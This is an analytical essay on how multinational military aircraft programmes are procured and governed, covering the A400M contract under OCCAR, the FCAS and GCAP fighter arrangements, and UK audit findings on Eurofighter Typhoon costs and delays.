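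The contract gave OCCAR less information than a normal weapons contract would have. In its August 2009 answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 49362*, the French defence ministry explained that, before each delivery, OCCAR could do little about the schedule except check whether AMSL had reached its milestones.

Milestones are a slow way to discover a problem. Suppose a three-year task falls six months behind in its first year. If the only milestone is at the end, the customer may not learn of the delay for another two years unless the contractor discloses it. EADS did not admit to development problems on the A400M until 2007, according to AINonline (2009), although the first flight was due in January 2008. Masseret and Gautier suspected that the lack of a joint risk assessment had made people in the company reluctant to report difficulties to their superiors or to the customer.

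OCCAR also had little authority to respond. It had to go back to the states even to settle whether the engine needed a propeller brake, and any decision that affected costs required unanimity. In the Senate's follow-up investigation, *Rapport d'information sur le suivi de l'A400M*, Auban, Reiner and Gautier (2012) concluded that OCCAR had spent too much time explaining problems to the states and waiting for answers. The Cour des comptes agreed that the narrow limits on what OCCAR could decide had slowed the programme.

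OCCAR's sanctions were strong on paper. AMSL owed penalties for late delivery, and if the first flight was more than 14 months late, the states could cancel the programme and recover the money they had paid. They gained that option in spring 2009.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to the contract. The Assemblée nationale report argued that giving AMSL broad responsibility had limited political interference and helped the programme cope with delays, and it considered OCCAR effective. Everyone Masseret and Gautier interviewed about OCCAR thought it did its job properly. The senators wanted to keep the penalties on both sides and thought this kind of contract could have saved time if EADS had managed itself and its suppliers better. They objected mainly to the lack of dialogue and to the failure to assess the risks before signing.

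### Why governments negotiated the settlement

In December 2008 AMSL stopped committing itself to delivery dates and again proposed that the states take responsibility for the engine. The states agreed a moratorium from April to July 2009 rather than wait for the cancellation clause to take effect and then use it. During the moratorium, a group of experts examined the programme and concluded that the aircraft was still feasible. On 24 July the defence ministers met at France's invitation and decided to open negotiations.

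The governments reached an agreement in principle with EADS and Airbus Military in March 2010. In April 2011, OCCAR's director signed the contract amendment that put it into effect, according to Al Defaiya's *A400M Contract Amendment Signed* (2011). OCCAR could not have made this deal alone, because only the states could agree to pay more.

The threat to cancel was also weak, because the states still needed transport aircraft. Masseret and Gautier estimated that 50 A400Ms would cost France about €8 billion, while an American fleet with similar capacity would cost about €12 billion. The settlement raised the French price by €556 million and added €417 million in export support, which the company would repay from future sales. Even if France never recovered that support, keeping the A400M was about €3 billion cheaper than replacing it. The figures are rough, but the gap is large enough to explain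 why EADS could expect France to negotiate.

France also worried that strict enforcement would harm EADS. The senators thought the company should suffer for underestimating the risks, but did not want penalties to weaken a company they considered part of Europe's sovereignty.

The fixed price still protected the states to some extent. Under a cost-plus contract, they would have paid the whole €6.2 billion overrun. Instead, EADS absorbed about two-thirds of it, and the states paid the rest and waived their compensation for delay.

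The amendment also gave OCCAR better tools for managing the contract. Production payments now depended on actual progress, whereas they had previously fallen due on fixed dates and the states had only a limited right to suspend them. AMSL improved its reporting and began to introduce earned value management, a method that compares the work completed with the work planned and the money spent. The maximum penalty for delay doubled, although AMSL could get a six-month grace period under certain conditions. The French defence minister said that states needed regular, detailed reports even under fixed-price contracts, according to Bruxelles2's *The A400M comes out of the tunnel* (2010).

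OCCAR used its position after the settlement to resist a further claim from AMSL, which argued that the formula for adjusting prices to inflation did not reflect the real cost of labour and materials in the aircraft industry. OCCAR reviewed the claim and rejected it because it thought AMSL had not shown that the formula put the company at a disadvantage.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Question | Eurofighter | A400M contract of 2003 | A400M after the 2011 amendment |
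|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price? | NETMA negotiates with the consortia | OCCAR and AMSL, after an international competition | Governments and EADS agreed an increase |
| Who sees costs and progress? | National price auditors examine companies in their own countries | OCCAR mainly checks milestones | OCCAR receives fuller progress reports |
| Who bears overruns? | Largely the states in early development; the companies under later fixed prices | AMSL | EADS took about two-thirds of the existing overrun |
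| Who can order a change? | All four states together, or one state for its own aircraft | The participating states, unanimously if it affects costs | The participating states, unanimously if it affects costs |

After two years of talks with its customers, Airbus signed another amendment in 2019 that set a new delivery schedule and a new plan for the aircraft's military capabilities, according to Engineering News' *Airbus signs amended contract with launch customers for A400M airlifter*. OCCAR has since signed a five-year contract directly with EPI to support the engines in service, as Le Journal de l'Aviation reported, so for that work Airbus is no longer responsible for a supplier it did not freely choose.

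### Auditors and inspectors

Under Article 29 of the Convention, OCCAR can ask national authorities to audit a contractor's prices, costs and quality controls, so it does not need its own price auditors. This saves money and gives OCCAR access to people who already know the companies. But the auditors may work for a government that wants the company to do well, and their methods can differ. If one country lets companies charge for idle factory space and another does not, identical work will appear to have different costs. The article therefore calls for members to make every effort to harmonise how they calculate prices.

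Article 44 lets national auditors examine OCCAR's documents so that they can report to their parliaments, but it covers only what OCCAR holds. If a contract gives OCCAR little more than a list of milestones, the auditors will not find the contractor's internal forecasts in OCCAR's files.

Commercial confidentiality can make public scrutiny harder still. The A400M contract had a confidentiality clause, and Masseret and Gautier struggled for a long time to obtain the contract, the specifications and the agreements between governments. They had to leave the most sensitive parts out of their report. The participating states were not normally told the details of each other's orders either.

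National auditors can still influence a programme through their own governments. In a highly critical report published in May 1995, Germany's federal audit office claimed that each Eurofighter could cost up to DM170 million. According to Barrie, the report delayed the signing of the memorandum that reorganised the programme. Such scrutiny works because it reaches a government before that government has committed itself, but it also makes the other partners wait while one country debates internally.

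OCCAR's A400M division has its own engineers and administrators and is based in Toulouse, near Airbus. Being nearby makes it easier for staff to ask the company questions, but does not oblige it to answer. Under the original contract, OCCAR still did not get enough warning of the A400M's problems.

### Acceptance and certification

Before accepting an aircraft, the customer has to confirm that it meets the contract and is safe to fly. For the A400M, one international team does this for all the participating states. The 2011 amendment made acceptance more flexible by dividing the aircraft's military functions into six successive standards. The states could start using early aircraft for basic transport while withholding some payment until the fifth standard was ready. AMSL had to upgrade the early aircraft at its own expense.

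Certification can also reveal problems that an agency has missed. The states required the A400M to meet civil safety rules when flying as a civil aircraft. Europe's aviation safety agency would not certify the engine's control software without records of how EPI's developers had written it, and they had not followed the civil procedures. Industry complained that the requirement was excessive and that the aircraft might have flown sooner under an ordinary military programme. But the safety agency neither bought nor built the A400M, so it had less reason than the states or industry to overlook the missing records.

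Eurofighter's partners moved some certification work to industry. In 2014 defence ministries, NETMA and the companies met for two days in Edinburgh, where industry suggested ways to reduce lead times, according to Al Defaiya's *Eurofighter, NETMA Welcome Ministerial Talks* (2014). A ministerial task force on Eurofighter later proposed adopting EMAR 21, a common European standard for approving military aircraft designs. In early 2016 NETMA and Eurofighter GmbH signed an agreement under which industry took over certification work that its customers had previously done, according to Maass's *Eurofighter, NETMA to streamline certification process* (2016).

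Senior defence officials from the four states had first signed certificates recognising each other's approvals. The change should reduce duplication, since the companies already hold most of the technical evidence. It also gives more of the checking to organisations that benefit from a quick approval, so the authorities need enough engineers of their own to notice poor evidence.

### When a customer also owns the supplier

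The strongest objection to all these arrangements is that a government cannot be kept apart from a company it partly owns. In 2009 the French state had an indirect 15 per cent stake in EADS, because it owned 60 per cent of a holding company that held 25 per cent of EADS. A Spanish state company held another 5.49 per cent. By 2018 EADS had become Airbus, and its largest shareholders were German, French and Spanish state-owned companies.

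If AMSL had paid the states a €100 million penalty for late delivery, divided according to their orders, EADS would have borne €90 million of it through its 90 per cent share of AMSL.

| State | Share of the penalty | Loss as a shareholder | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €33.3m | – | €33.3m |
| France | €27.8m | €13.5m | €14.3m |
| Spain | €15.0m | €4.9m | €10.1m |
| United Kingdom | €13.9m | – | €13.9m |

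France would have lost almost half the benefit of enforcing the contract, but it would still have gained overall. Its shareholding alone therefore does not explain why it preferred to negotiate.

The states' behaviour in early 2009 only weakly supports the objection. The German defence minister insisted that contracts must be kept and the British minister threatened to withdraw, while France organised the renegotiation. But Germany's old transport aircraft could fly until at least 2015, and Britain already had modern American ones. France needed the A400M sooner, so it would have had reason to compromise even if it had owned no shares.

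A government can also protect a company it does not own. In the early 1980s, as Panavia's Tornado production passed its peak, it was clear that industrial capacity would shrink without another major project, according to a history published by the RAF. Governments that want to preserve design teams and factories will hesitate to cancel a contract or move work elsewhere.

A company integrated across borders reduces one part of this problem because it can organise work without asking a national partner company to give something up. MBDA, a missile manufacturer owned by Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, makes the Aster anti-aircraft missile for France and Italy under an OCCAR programme. The Cour des comptes estimated that joint production cost about 10 per cent less than smaller national production runs would have, and it attributed part of the saving to MBDA's integrated structure. However,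 the two countries had also agreed on common requirements, and a missile is simpler than a transport aircraft.

An integrated supplier is no easier to punish than a consortium, and if it is the only company in Europe able to build the product, its customers may depend on it even more. Customers can best use their bargaining power before they sign, when they can still change the specification or delay the programme. Masseret and Gautier recommended that states and industry identify the main technical risks together at that stage, and that the states pay for studies to reduce them if necessary. According to AMSL, the A400M's customers had refused to fund such a risk-reduction programme, estimated to cost $500 million, because they thought the fixed price should cover it.

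## Buying through one nation or through a joint organisation: FCAS and GCAP

Two groups of states began new fighter programmes after most of these lessons were available, and they organised the buying differently. For the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), France, Germany and Spain let the French procurement office sign contracts for all three. For the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan set up a new agency by treaty and gave it the power to sign contracts. All of these states except Japan had already bought aircraft through a joint agency, either NETMA or OCCAR.

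### FCAS: the French office buys for three

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The programme was meant to link a crewed fighter to drones through a secure network called the combat cloud. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put the cost at €100 billion.

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), which buys equipment for the French forces, signed the joint FCAS contracts on behalf of France, Germany and Spain. The three states did not create an organisation with legal personality. In December 2022 the DGA signed a contract worth €3.2 billion for about three and a half years of research and design work before any demonstrator aircraft could fly.

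A joint project team of French, German and Spanish officials was based at Arcueil, just outside Paris. They worked on the technical requirements, examined the companies' proposals and followed progress, which is much of what NETMA's staff do. But the team was not a legal person, so the companies' contracts were with the DGA.

The DGA could sign a contract only after the ministries had agreed on the content of the phase and how to split the cost, and each had secured its national funding. In Germany, securing the funding required a vote in the Bundestag's budget committee, which must approve any defence contract above €25 million.

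The slowest step was reaching agreement between the companies. The German committee approved money for the design phase in June 2021, but the DGA could not sign the contract for another 18 months, mainly because Dassault Aviation and Airbus disagreed over who would control the fighter's design. Faster voting among the governments would not have shortened that delay.

The way the states shared the work made this argument harder to settle. Each state paid a third of the cost and expected about a third of the work. Dassault was supposed to lead on the fighter, but Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so Dassault could expect about one third of the work and Airbus two thirds. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained that his company could not lead properly from that position.

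Using the DGA had clear advantages because it already had procurement rules, lawyers and engineers, and could place contracts without waiting for a treaty to be ratified. However, Germany and Spain had to rely on an office that was also Dassault's main customer at home. They could protect themselves through the agreements between ministries and by withholding money for the next phase, but these measures are poorly suited to settling detailed design disputes, such as one over the shape of a wing.

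### The end of the joint fighter

In June 2026 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to drop the fighter. According to Rinke's German sources, the two leaders had met at a summit in Montenegro and seen no prospect of ending a months-long deadlock.

The companies were still arguing over control and specifications, and the governments wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and he had openly questioned whether it needed a new crewed fighter.

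Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the end of FCAS on differing military requirements and a dispute with Dassault over intellectual property. Sprenger (2026), in *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*, reported him as saying that Paris and Berlin had been unable to make the companies co-operate and that Germany would not set up a programme this way again. Pistorius did not say which part of the arrangement he would change.

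Some of the wider project may survive. In June, officials were looking for a way to keep the FCAS name for the combat cloud and other systems around the fighter. Sprenger (2026) reports in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing contracts were due to end during 2026 and that German and Spanish companies wanted their governments to keep paying for the technology.

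Pistorius said Germany could buy more American F-35s, join another country's programme, or start and lead a new one with Airbus and other partners. In the autumn, Airbus was still waiting for the German and Spanish governments to choose a partnership and was pressing them to decide soon, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*.

### What the GCAP convention settles

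The GCAP treaty, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full, creates the GCAP International Government Organisation, or GIGO. GIGO consists of a steering committee, which is its board, and an agency. Each state appoints the same number of representatives to the committee, including a head of delegation, and the heads of delegation take turns as chair.

The convention contains no general voting rule. Article 7 leaves the committee's decision processes to a "further arrangement" between the national authorities. The convention specifies unanimity only for a few matters.

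| Decision | Rule in the convention |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions of the steering committee | Left to a further arrangement |
| Electing the chief executive | The committee elects, but the treaty states no majority |
| Creating subordinate committees | Unanimity in the committee |
| Letting the agency negotiate with a possible new member | Unanimity in the committee |
| Admitting a new member | Unanimity among the states |
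| Amending the convention | Unanimity, then ratification or acceptance by every state |
| Dissolving the organisation | Unanimity among the states |

OCCAR's founders put their voting rules in the treaty, which made the rules slow to change. GCAP's members can change their ordinary voting rule without amending the convention if the authorities agree. The drawback is that a parliament could ratify the convention without approving any particular voting rule. Three governments that must each provide their own funding will probably want a veto over large commitments, but the convention does not guarantee them one.

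The convention leaves much else to further arrangements, including the approval of each phase, the form of the states' payments, and the agency's structure and procurement procedures. The three states could therefore agree on a treaty quickly, but outsiders cannot tell from it how independent the agency is.

### The agency and its chief executive

The agency negotiates, signs and manages the contracts on behalf of GIGO. The states may decide in a further arrangement which contracts the steering committee must approve first. They could require approval for every main contract, as at NETMA, which might leave the chief executive almost no freedom. If they required it only for the largest contracts, the chief executive might have much more freedom than NETMA's general manager.

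The agency also breaks the military requirement into contract packages. If it finds that industry cannot meet a requirement, it must return to the committee with a proposed solution. It can place contracts for one or two of the states as well as for all three, so a state that wants its own upgrade can buy it through the agency.

The chief executive answers directly to the committee for running the agency. The directors of the main departments assist the chief executive, and the states share out these senior posts so that no country dominates. The chief executive can waive the legal immunity of ordinary staff after consulting the committee, but does not have to follow its opinion. Only the committee can waive the immunity of the chief executive or the directors.

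Most of the staff are government officials from the three countries, and officials must hold the posts that the committee defines as key. The agency can also hire other nationals of the three states and bring in specialists from elsewhere for a limited time. Appointments depend on competence but take "due account" of what each state contributes. Like OCCAR's members, the governments promise not to influence the staff in their work, but the convention does not require the staff to sign a declaration of independence like OCCAR's. An official on loan from a ministry may therefore feel loyal to both the ministry and the agency.

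If the states disagree about the convention's meaning, it provides only for consultation, whereas an OCCAR member can take such a dispute to arbitration. Contractors have better protection, because their contracts should include an arbitration clause whenever possible, and GIGO cannot claim immunity in a contract dispute if the contract has no arbitration clause or similar binding procedure. The organisation bears international liability for its actions and must compensate the states for certain losses. Those payments would still fall largely on the same three states, which provide most of its money.

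National auditors have much the same access as at OCCAR: they can examine the agency's documents but not the contractors' own files.

### Exports and new members

The founders considered exports important enough to mention in the treaty's preamble. The states promise to support each other's sales and must create a common mechanism for exporting the aircraft, its parts and its technology. The agency runs this mechanism under the committee's supervision, as far as national laws allow.

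The convention does not say what happens if the three states still disagree about a customer after high-level consultations. Since each state's own export laws still apply, a partner that controls an essential component could probably stop the sale. This mattered especially for Japan, which has long restricted arms exports. *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane* (Chavez, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Japan was speeding up changes to its rules for the aircraft.

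Joining GCAP requires two unanimous decisions. All the steering committee's members must agree to let the agency begin negotiations, and all the existing member states must later agree to the accession. Exploratory talks can begin before either vote, but the agency must ask the committee for direction.

### Edgewing and the chain of contracts

GIGO's main contractor is Edgewing, a joint venture in which BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Co. (JAIEC) each own a third. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Japan's aerospace trade association set up JAIEC. Edgewing is responsible for the design throughout the aircraft's life, while its parent companies do much of the manufacturing as subcontractors.

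Like Eurofighter GmbH, Edgewing is owned by companies that represent the participating states. But Edgewing's owners hold equal shares, and no state's work has to go through a company that also represents another state. This avoids the imbalance that Dassault complained about.

The founders also divided the top jobs and the headquarters among their countries. The government organisation and the joint venture are both based in Britain. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023), the government organisation's first chief executive was to come from Japan and the joint venture's first head from Italy. This division gives each country a visible role but does not settle who designs which part of the aircraft.

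In the *GCAP Trilateral Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, the ministers agreed that work would be proportionate to each country's financial and technical contributions. This resembles *juste retour* but is harder to calculate, because the value of a stealth coating or a radar design, unlike a payment, is open to negotiation. The looser formula gives the partners more freedom to assign work to the best company, but it also gives them more to argue about.

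The agency sends money and instructions to Edgewing, which passes them on to separate three-nation groups for the electronics and the engines. In September 2026 Edgewing gave the electronics consortium an 18-month contract for sensors and communications, according to WebWire's *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*.

GCAP's arrangement is closer to the A400M's than to the Typhoon's, whose engines NETMA buys separately. GCAP could run into the same difficulty as the A400M. If a supplier is late, the agency can hold Edgewing responsible, but Edgewing may find it hard to replace a consortium of the three countries' national champions.

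### GCAP in December 2026

GCAP is still going ahead, but it has already had funding problems. Britain's defence investment plan was due in 2025, but arguments over the defence budget delayed it until 30 June 2026. In April the partners gave Edgewing a three-month stopgap contract worth £686 million. The £4.6 billion contract that followed in July runs for 18 months, as Kington reported. It will fund the completion of the concept and assessment phase and further detailed design.

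The two contracts were worth about £229 million and £256 million a month, so the stopgap allowed work to continue at close to the later rate. But it gave the companies less certainty. With three months of funding, engineers can carry on with existing tasks, but a company will hesitate to hire people or order equipment for the next ones.

Britain has since promised GCAP £8.6 billion over four years, more than expected. But Francis Tusa, editor of *Defence Analysis*, told Kington that the British defence ministry had asked for £28 billion for its whole investment plan and received £15 billion. The government still had to find £4.7 billion of the £15 billion in the year's budget, and the ministry had to make £10.7 billion of savings.

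The Japanese government was reportedly so annoyed by the delay that its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, threatened to cancel a visit to Britain. By late November, Japan was considering cutting its own payments to GIGO, according to a report in the newspaper Sankei Shimbun summarised in *Μείωση της χρηματοδοτικής συμμετοχής της στο μαχητικό 6ης γενιάς GCAP* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). The government plans to spend slightly less than ¥60 trillion on defence over the five years from 2027, but the defence ministry is estimated to need ¥70–80 trillion.

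Under the looser work-share formula, a cut in one state's payments could lead to a dispute. Suppose each state pays £1 billion a year and Japan reduces its payment to £700 million. If the others do not make up the difference, Japan will be paying 26 per cent of a smaller budget. Its partners could then ask for some of its work, and Japan could reply that its technical contribution had not changed. The convention provides no arbitrator to settle the dispute.

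It is also unclear who else will join GCAP. Canada became an observer in July, the first addition to the three founders, according to *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet* (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026). German membership would be a much larger change. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke favourably of it on 8 October, and Merz raised possible co-operation on fighters during a visit to Tokyo three weeks later. Japan was still considering its response at the end of October, according to *Japan Weighs Response to German Interest in GCAP Fighter Program* (2026).

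FACTA's *日仏伊「次期戦闘機開発」に独合流／「35年運用開始」は遅延必至* (2026) reports that some Japanese defence insiders fear Germany's industry and negotiating skill would reduce Japan's influence. Its headline predicts that German entry would delay the aircraft beyond 2035. Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* reports that Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, insisted the venture could add industrial partners without undue delay. Zoff has an interest in reassuring future customers, but he is also better placed than most to know which work remains unassigned.

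Japan can block Germany from joining GCAP because admission must be unanimous. Japan's bargaining position is therefore strongest before it consents, when it can ask for guarantees about work and technology in return.

### Would an agency have saved FCAS?

FCAS had no joint agency and no longer includes a fighter, while GCAP has a joint agency and continues. This is weak evidence that a joint agency helps a programme last, because the two programmes also differed in their members, companies and aircraft requirements.

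An agency could have helped FCAS in some ways. Germany and Spain might have trusted a neutral office more than the DGA to judge a dispute involving Dassault. A treaty could also have set rules for sharing technology in advance. Article 5 of the GCAP convention requires the states to support the transfer between them of information generated in the programme, as far as their laws and security interests allow. But that duty falls on governments, and it does not cover the knowledge a company had before the programme began, which is often what the company most wants to protect.

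An agency probably could not have resolved the main disputes. It could not have made Dassault accept less control, or decided for France and Germany whether the aircraft should be able to land on a carrier. The three states could have created a joint venture with equal owners without an agency, and still let the DGA sign the contract. If GCAP's companies have stayed together because of its industrial structure, the agency has contributed little to that.

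A programme agency may partly be a sign that its members have already settled their worst disagreements, or that the states that could not agree have left. France took part in the early talks on Eurofighter but left in 1985, after disagreements over who would lead the design and over its wish for a lighter fighter that could fly from carriers. The remaining four states set up NEFMA two years later.

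A partner's bargaining power also depends on whether it could build the aircraft without the others. Dassault had designed and built the Rafale without foreign partners, so France could consider doing the same again, which made any threat to leave FCAS credible. Japan began with a plan for a mainly domestic fighter in 2018, but the high development cost was one reason it turned to partners. A state with no affordable alternative will put up with more from its partners, whether one nation or a joint organisation signs the contracts.

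The British funding delay is not evidence for either model. GIGO has legal personality but still could not sign a long contract until Britain found its share, and the DGA would have been in the same position. It is also too early to judge the models by GCAP's record. GIGO had not yet started work in November 2024, when the UK government announced that all three parliaments had approved the convention, and it is not due to deliver any aircraft for years. Its current development contract runs out around the beginning of 2028, when the three governments will again have to provide the money at the same time.

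## Typhoon: what auditors found about joint decisions

A joint agency has run the Eurofighter Typhoon programme since 1987, giving it a much longer record than GCAP. A 2011 National Audit Office report provides the most detailed public evidence of what joint decisions cost the programme. The auditors found that Britain would pay £20.2 billion to develop and produce 160 aircraft, £3.5 billion more than the ministry had expected to pay for 232. They blamed much of the increase on the way the four partners worked together, but could not say exactly how much.

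### How the auditors worked

The auditors did their fieldwork between August and November 2010. They checked the ministry's cost estimates against contracts, cost models and their own earlier reports, and they read the meeting papers of the British and international bodies that governed the project. They interviewed people at the ministry, its procurement agency, the air force and the companies. They list no interviews with the other three governments, so the report mostly gives the British view of disagreements between the partners.

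The auditors compared costs with the sums the ministry had approved for development in 1987 and for production in 1996. This comparison shows how far the programme departed from its forecasts, but not what the same aircraft would have cost under a different voting rule.

Part of the increase may also reflect poor forecasting. Consultants found the Typhoon's production cost roughly in line with the trend for similar aircraft, which suggests that the 1996 estimate was too low.

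FlightGlobal reported that the auditors agreed to omit all new cost information on the Typhoon from their review of major projects for the year to March 2005, which leaves a gap in the public record.

### The extra £3.5 billion

Britain had approved £3.2 billion for development, which ended up costing £6.7 billion. Production stayed within the approved £13.5 billion, but Britain got 72 fewer aircraft for the money. Including both development and production, the cost of each aircraft rose by 75 per cent, from £72 million to £126 million. The ministry reported a unit cost of £73 million, which left out development. The Public Accounts Committee (2011), which examines government spending for the House of Commons, told the ministry to include all the costs in future.

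The 75 per cent rise in cost per aircraft partly reflects the smaller order. Of the £54 million increase, about £22 million comes from growth in development costs, £6 million from spreading the original development budget over fewer aircraft, and the remaining £26 million from spending the same production budget on fewer aircraft. Britain cut its order because its needs had changed and it could not afford more, although rising costs presumably made the original number harder to afford.

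The auditors divided the £3.5 billion as follows.

| Cause | Increase |
|---|---|
| Joint arrangements, obligations to partners and technical complexity | £2.2 billion |
| Cost of capital, mainly because of delays | About £1 billion |
| Changes to the aircraft's equipment, weapons and sensors | £332 million |

The cost of capital is a charge for the public money tied up in a project, so it grows when the project runs late.

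The auditors thought the causes behind the £2.2 billion were too closely linked to put a separate figure on each. For example, a complicated computer costs more to develop if four companies each have to write part of its software, so the extra cost comes from both the technology and the work-share rule.

Even if joint working had caused all of the £2.2 billion and all of the capital charges, it would account for £3.2 billion, or 16 per cent of what Britain was paying. Joint working's actual share of the overrun must be lower, because a national aircraft would also have had technical problems. But the audit gives no minimum, and the original budget presumably already included some of the cost of working with partners.

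### The delay

The first Typhoon reached the Royal Air Force in June 2003, 54 months later than planned. The auditors attributed 22 months of the delay to the joint arrangements and 32 to the complexity of the technology. They added that rigid work-share rules had made the technical problems worse, so some of the 32 months were also due to collaboration.

The joint arrangements behind the 22 months included the committees, the contracts with industry and how the partners managed them, as well as the need for consensus, so the figure does not measure slow voting alone.

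Dividing the £2.2 billion in the same proportion as the months would attribute about £900 million to the joint arrangements. However, costs may not be proportional to time, because a month in which governments argue could cost much less than a month in which engineers rebuild a computer.

### What the 1995 audit found

The auditors had reached similar conclusions sixteen years earlier, in the National Audit Office's *Eurofighter 2000* (1995). By then the aircraft was three years late and Britain's costs were £2.2 billion over budget, at £14.9 billion, according to Barrie. (The £2.2 billion figure in the 2011 report is unrelated.) The 1995 report called the management "cumbersome and bureaucratic" and found that unclear accountability made problems hard to resolve.

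*Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* (Brown, 1995) reported that development costs had risen by £662 million, or 23 per cent. The RAF also had to spend £104 million to keep older aircraft flying while it waited. The auditors thought work-sharing was the main cause of the delay, and their clearest example was the flight-control computers.

Eurofighter is deliberately unstable, so it depends on its computers to stay under control. The partners divided the software for these computers into four parts. When the British company GEC Marconi Avionics put the parts together, they did not work properly and it had to send them back. The only equipment that could test the computers running together was at the German partner company, so GEC Marconi could test them only one at a time. GEC Marconi believed it could have done the job alone for a third less, though it had an interest in saying so.

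To fix the computers, the partners would have had to give one company responsibility for the whole system, and three countries would have lost some of their work. Faster voting would not have fixed the problem, because the partners had already agreed to split the work.

Other problems did come from the decision process. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that decisions during early development passed through four levels and some 50 committees, and that each level required consensus. With four partner nations, a proposal that went through every level needed 16 national consents. The agency had no clear authority to settle matters sooner.

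Of the 44 joint programmes for which the auditors had reliable information in 2001, 34 required unanimity in their senior committee, so the veto alone does not make Eurofighter unusual.

### The reforms of 1995 and 1996

The partners used the already planned merger of the Eurofighter and Tornado agencies to review how they managed the programme. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that they had agreed to define the new agency's role more precisely, improve its procedures and clarify what the senior committees were responsible for (Hansard).

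NETMA began work in 1996 with a revised charter meant to speed up decisions. It introduced performance reports and risk management. But the states kept their vetoes and continued to share work in proportion to their orders. They had still been negotiating those shares in November 1995, when the minister declined to speculate about the consequences of delay (Hansard 1995).

The slippage slowed after 1995, judging roughly by the ministry's forecasts. By the end of that year the ministry had put back the first delivery by 36 months, to December 2001, and the date later slipped by another 18 months. Better management may have helped, but a programme also has fewer surprises left as it nears completion. In 2011 the auditors thought their 1995 analysis of the joint arrangements was still valid.

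### Two ground-attack upgrades

Once the Typhoon was in service, all four partners had to agree on each joint upgrade, with a suggested limit of 40 working days. According to the 2011 audit, some key upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver. That period includes design, testing and installation, and the auditors did not say how much of it the companies spent waiting for governments.

The auditors compared two upgrades that let the Typhoon attack targets on the ground. Britain bought one by itself for its first production batch, and all four states bought the other for the second.

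| | Britain only | Four states |
|---|---|---|
| First request to industry | June 2004 | April 2005 |
| Ready | July 2008 | Forecast from June 2012 |
| Time taken | 4 years 1 month | 7 years 2 months |
| Cost to Britain | £119 million | £445 million, excluding new weapons |
| Main additions | Paveway II laser-guided bombs and a targeting pod | Paveway IV laser-guided bombs, a targeting pod and a new pilot interface |

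The joint upgrade was expected to take 37 months longer and cost Britain almost four times as much. But it was a bigger job, on aircraft with newer electronics. It was also unfinished when the auditors wrote, and the states had not fully defined what its first phase would include.

The RAF received its first aircraft from the second batch only in October 2008, 42 months after the request for the upgrade. Even if the four governments had agreed immediately, the RAF could not have had these aircraft ready for ground attack by July 2008.

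Some of the extra time probably came from working together, since even the use of test aircraft needed the consent of all four governments. But waiting for votes is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each government takes 40 working days on average, waiting for the last of the four adds about 43 working days to a decision. About 18 such decisions, one after another, would add up to 37 months.

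The faster upgrade was also poor value. Britain bought it to replace the Jaguar, a ground-attack aircraft it was retiring early. In 2009, a year after the upgrade was ready, the ministry decided to retire the air-defence version of the Tornado early to save money, and it prioritised air defence over ground attack for the Typhoon. By 2011 Britain was not using the Typhoon's ground-attack capability. The Public Accounts Committee found that the ministry could not show a thorough cost-benefit analysis for buying the upgrade or for deciding not to use it. If Britain had needed to persuade three partners to share the cost, they might have examined the case for the upgrade more closely.

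### Why the partners were in less of a hurry

In 2008–09 the RAF flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while each of the other partners flew fewer than 4,000. Britain also had a more urgent need for ground attack. A government that flies its aircraft less, and mainly wants them for air defence, has good reason to put off paying for a ground-attack upgrade. By 2011 the economic crisis had put all four defence budgets under pressure, and the auditors expected this to make the disagreements worse.

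Majority voting would not necessarily have helped Britain. If the other three states wanted to wait, they could have outvoted it, and Britain would still have needed a way to go ahead by itself. A majority rule would have saved time only when a minority was holding up an upgrade that most partners wanted, and the audit does not show how often that happened.

### Joint and national support contracts

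In 2009 Britain placed its own maintenance contracts with BAE Systems for the aircraft and Rolls-Royce for the engines, but the four states continued to buy aircraft spares and some repairs together. The auditors found that by autumn 2010 the two British contracts were largely meeting their targets, while the joint ones were not working as well.

One joint contract guaranteed repair times of 30 to 120 days for 65 critical items. Nearly half of the items Britain sent for repair did not qualify for the guarantee. Industry repaired only 71 per cent of the rest on time, so Britain got the promised service on fewer than four in ten of the items it sent.

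These problems contributed to a 13 per cent shortfall in the RAF's flying hours in 2009–10. The RAF temporarily grounded five pilots in 2010 because they had not flown enough. The Public Accounts Committee questioned whether it made sense to leave three aircraft, worth £378 million, on the ground as a source of parts.

The contracts covered different work, so this comparison is not exact either. The partners could also have written late-delivery penalties into the spares contract without changing how they voted. But all four governments would have had to agree, and each would have exposed a company in its own country to them.

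### Britain's own mistakes

In April 2011 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the form of collaboration had added to costs and delay. It said political considerations had shaped the arrangements in the 1980s more than commercial or military ones. The committee started from the auditors' report and took evidence only from the British ministry, so its conclusions do not independently confirm the audit.

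The committee also criticised decisions Britain had made alone. According to Public Finance's *PAC slams MoD's failure to control Typhoon costs*, the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, said the ministry could not explain why it had cancelled the third phase of the project in 2004 and reinstated it five years later. Authority was evidently divided within the ministry too, since the official accountable for the Typhoon in Britain could not make other parts of the ministry act and did not attend key meetings about exports.

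The defence secretary, Liam Fox, replied that the project was "under control and back on track" (UK Ministry of Defence, *RAF Typhoon Project 'Under Control and Back On Track'*, 2011). The auditors partly agreed, having found that costs had been stable since 2005 wherever the ministry had contracts in place.

### Decisions since 2011

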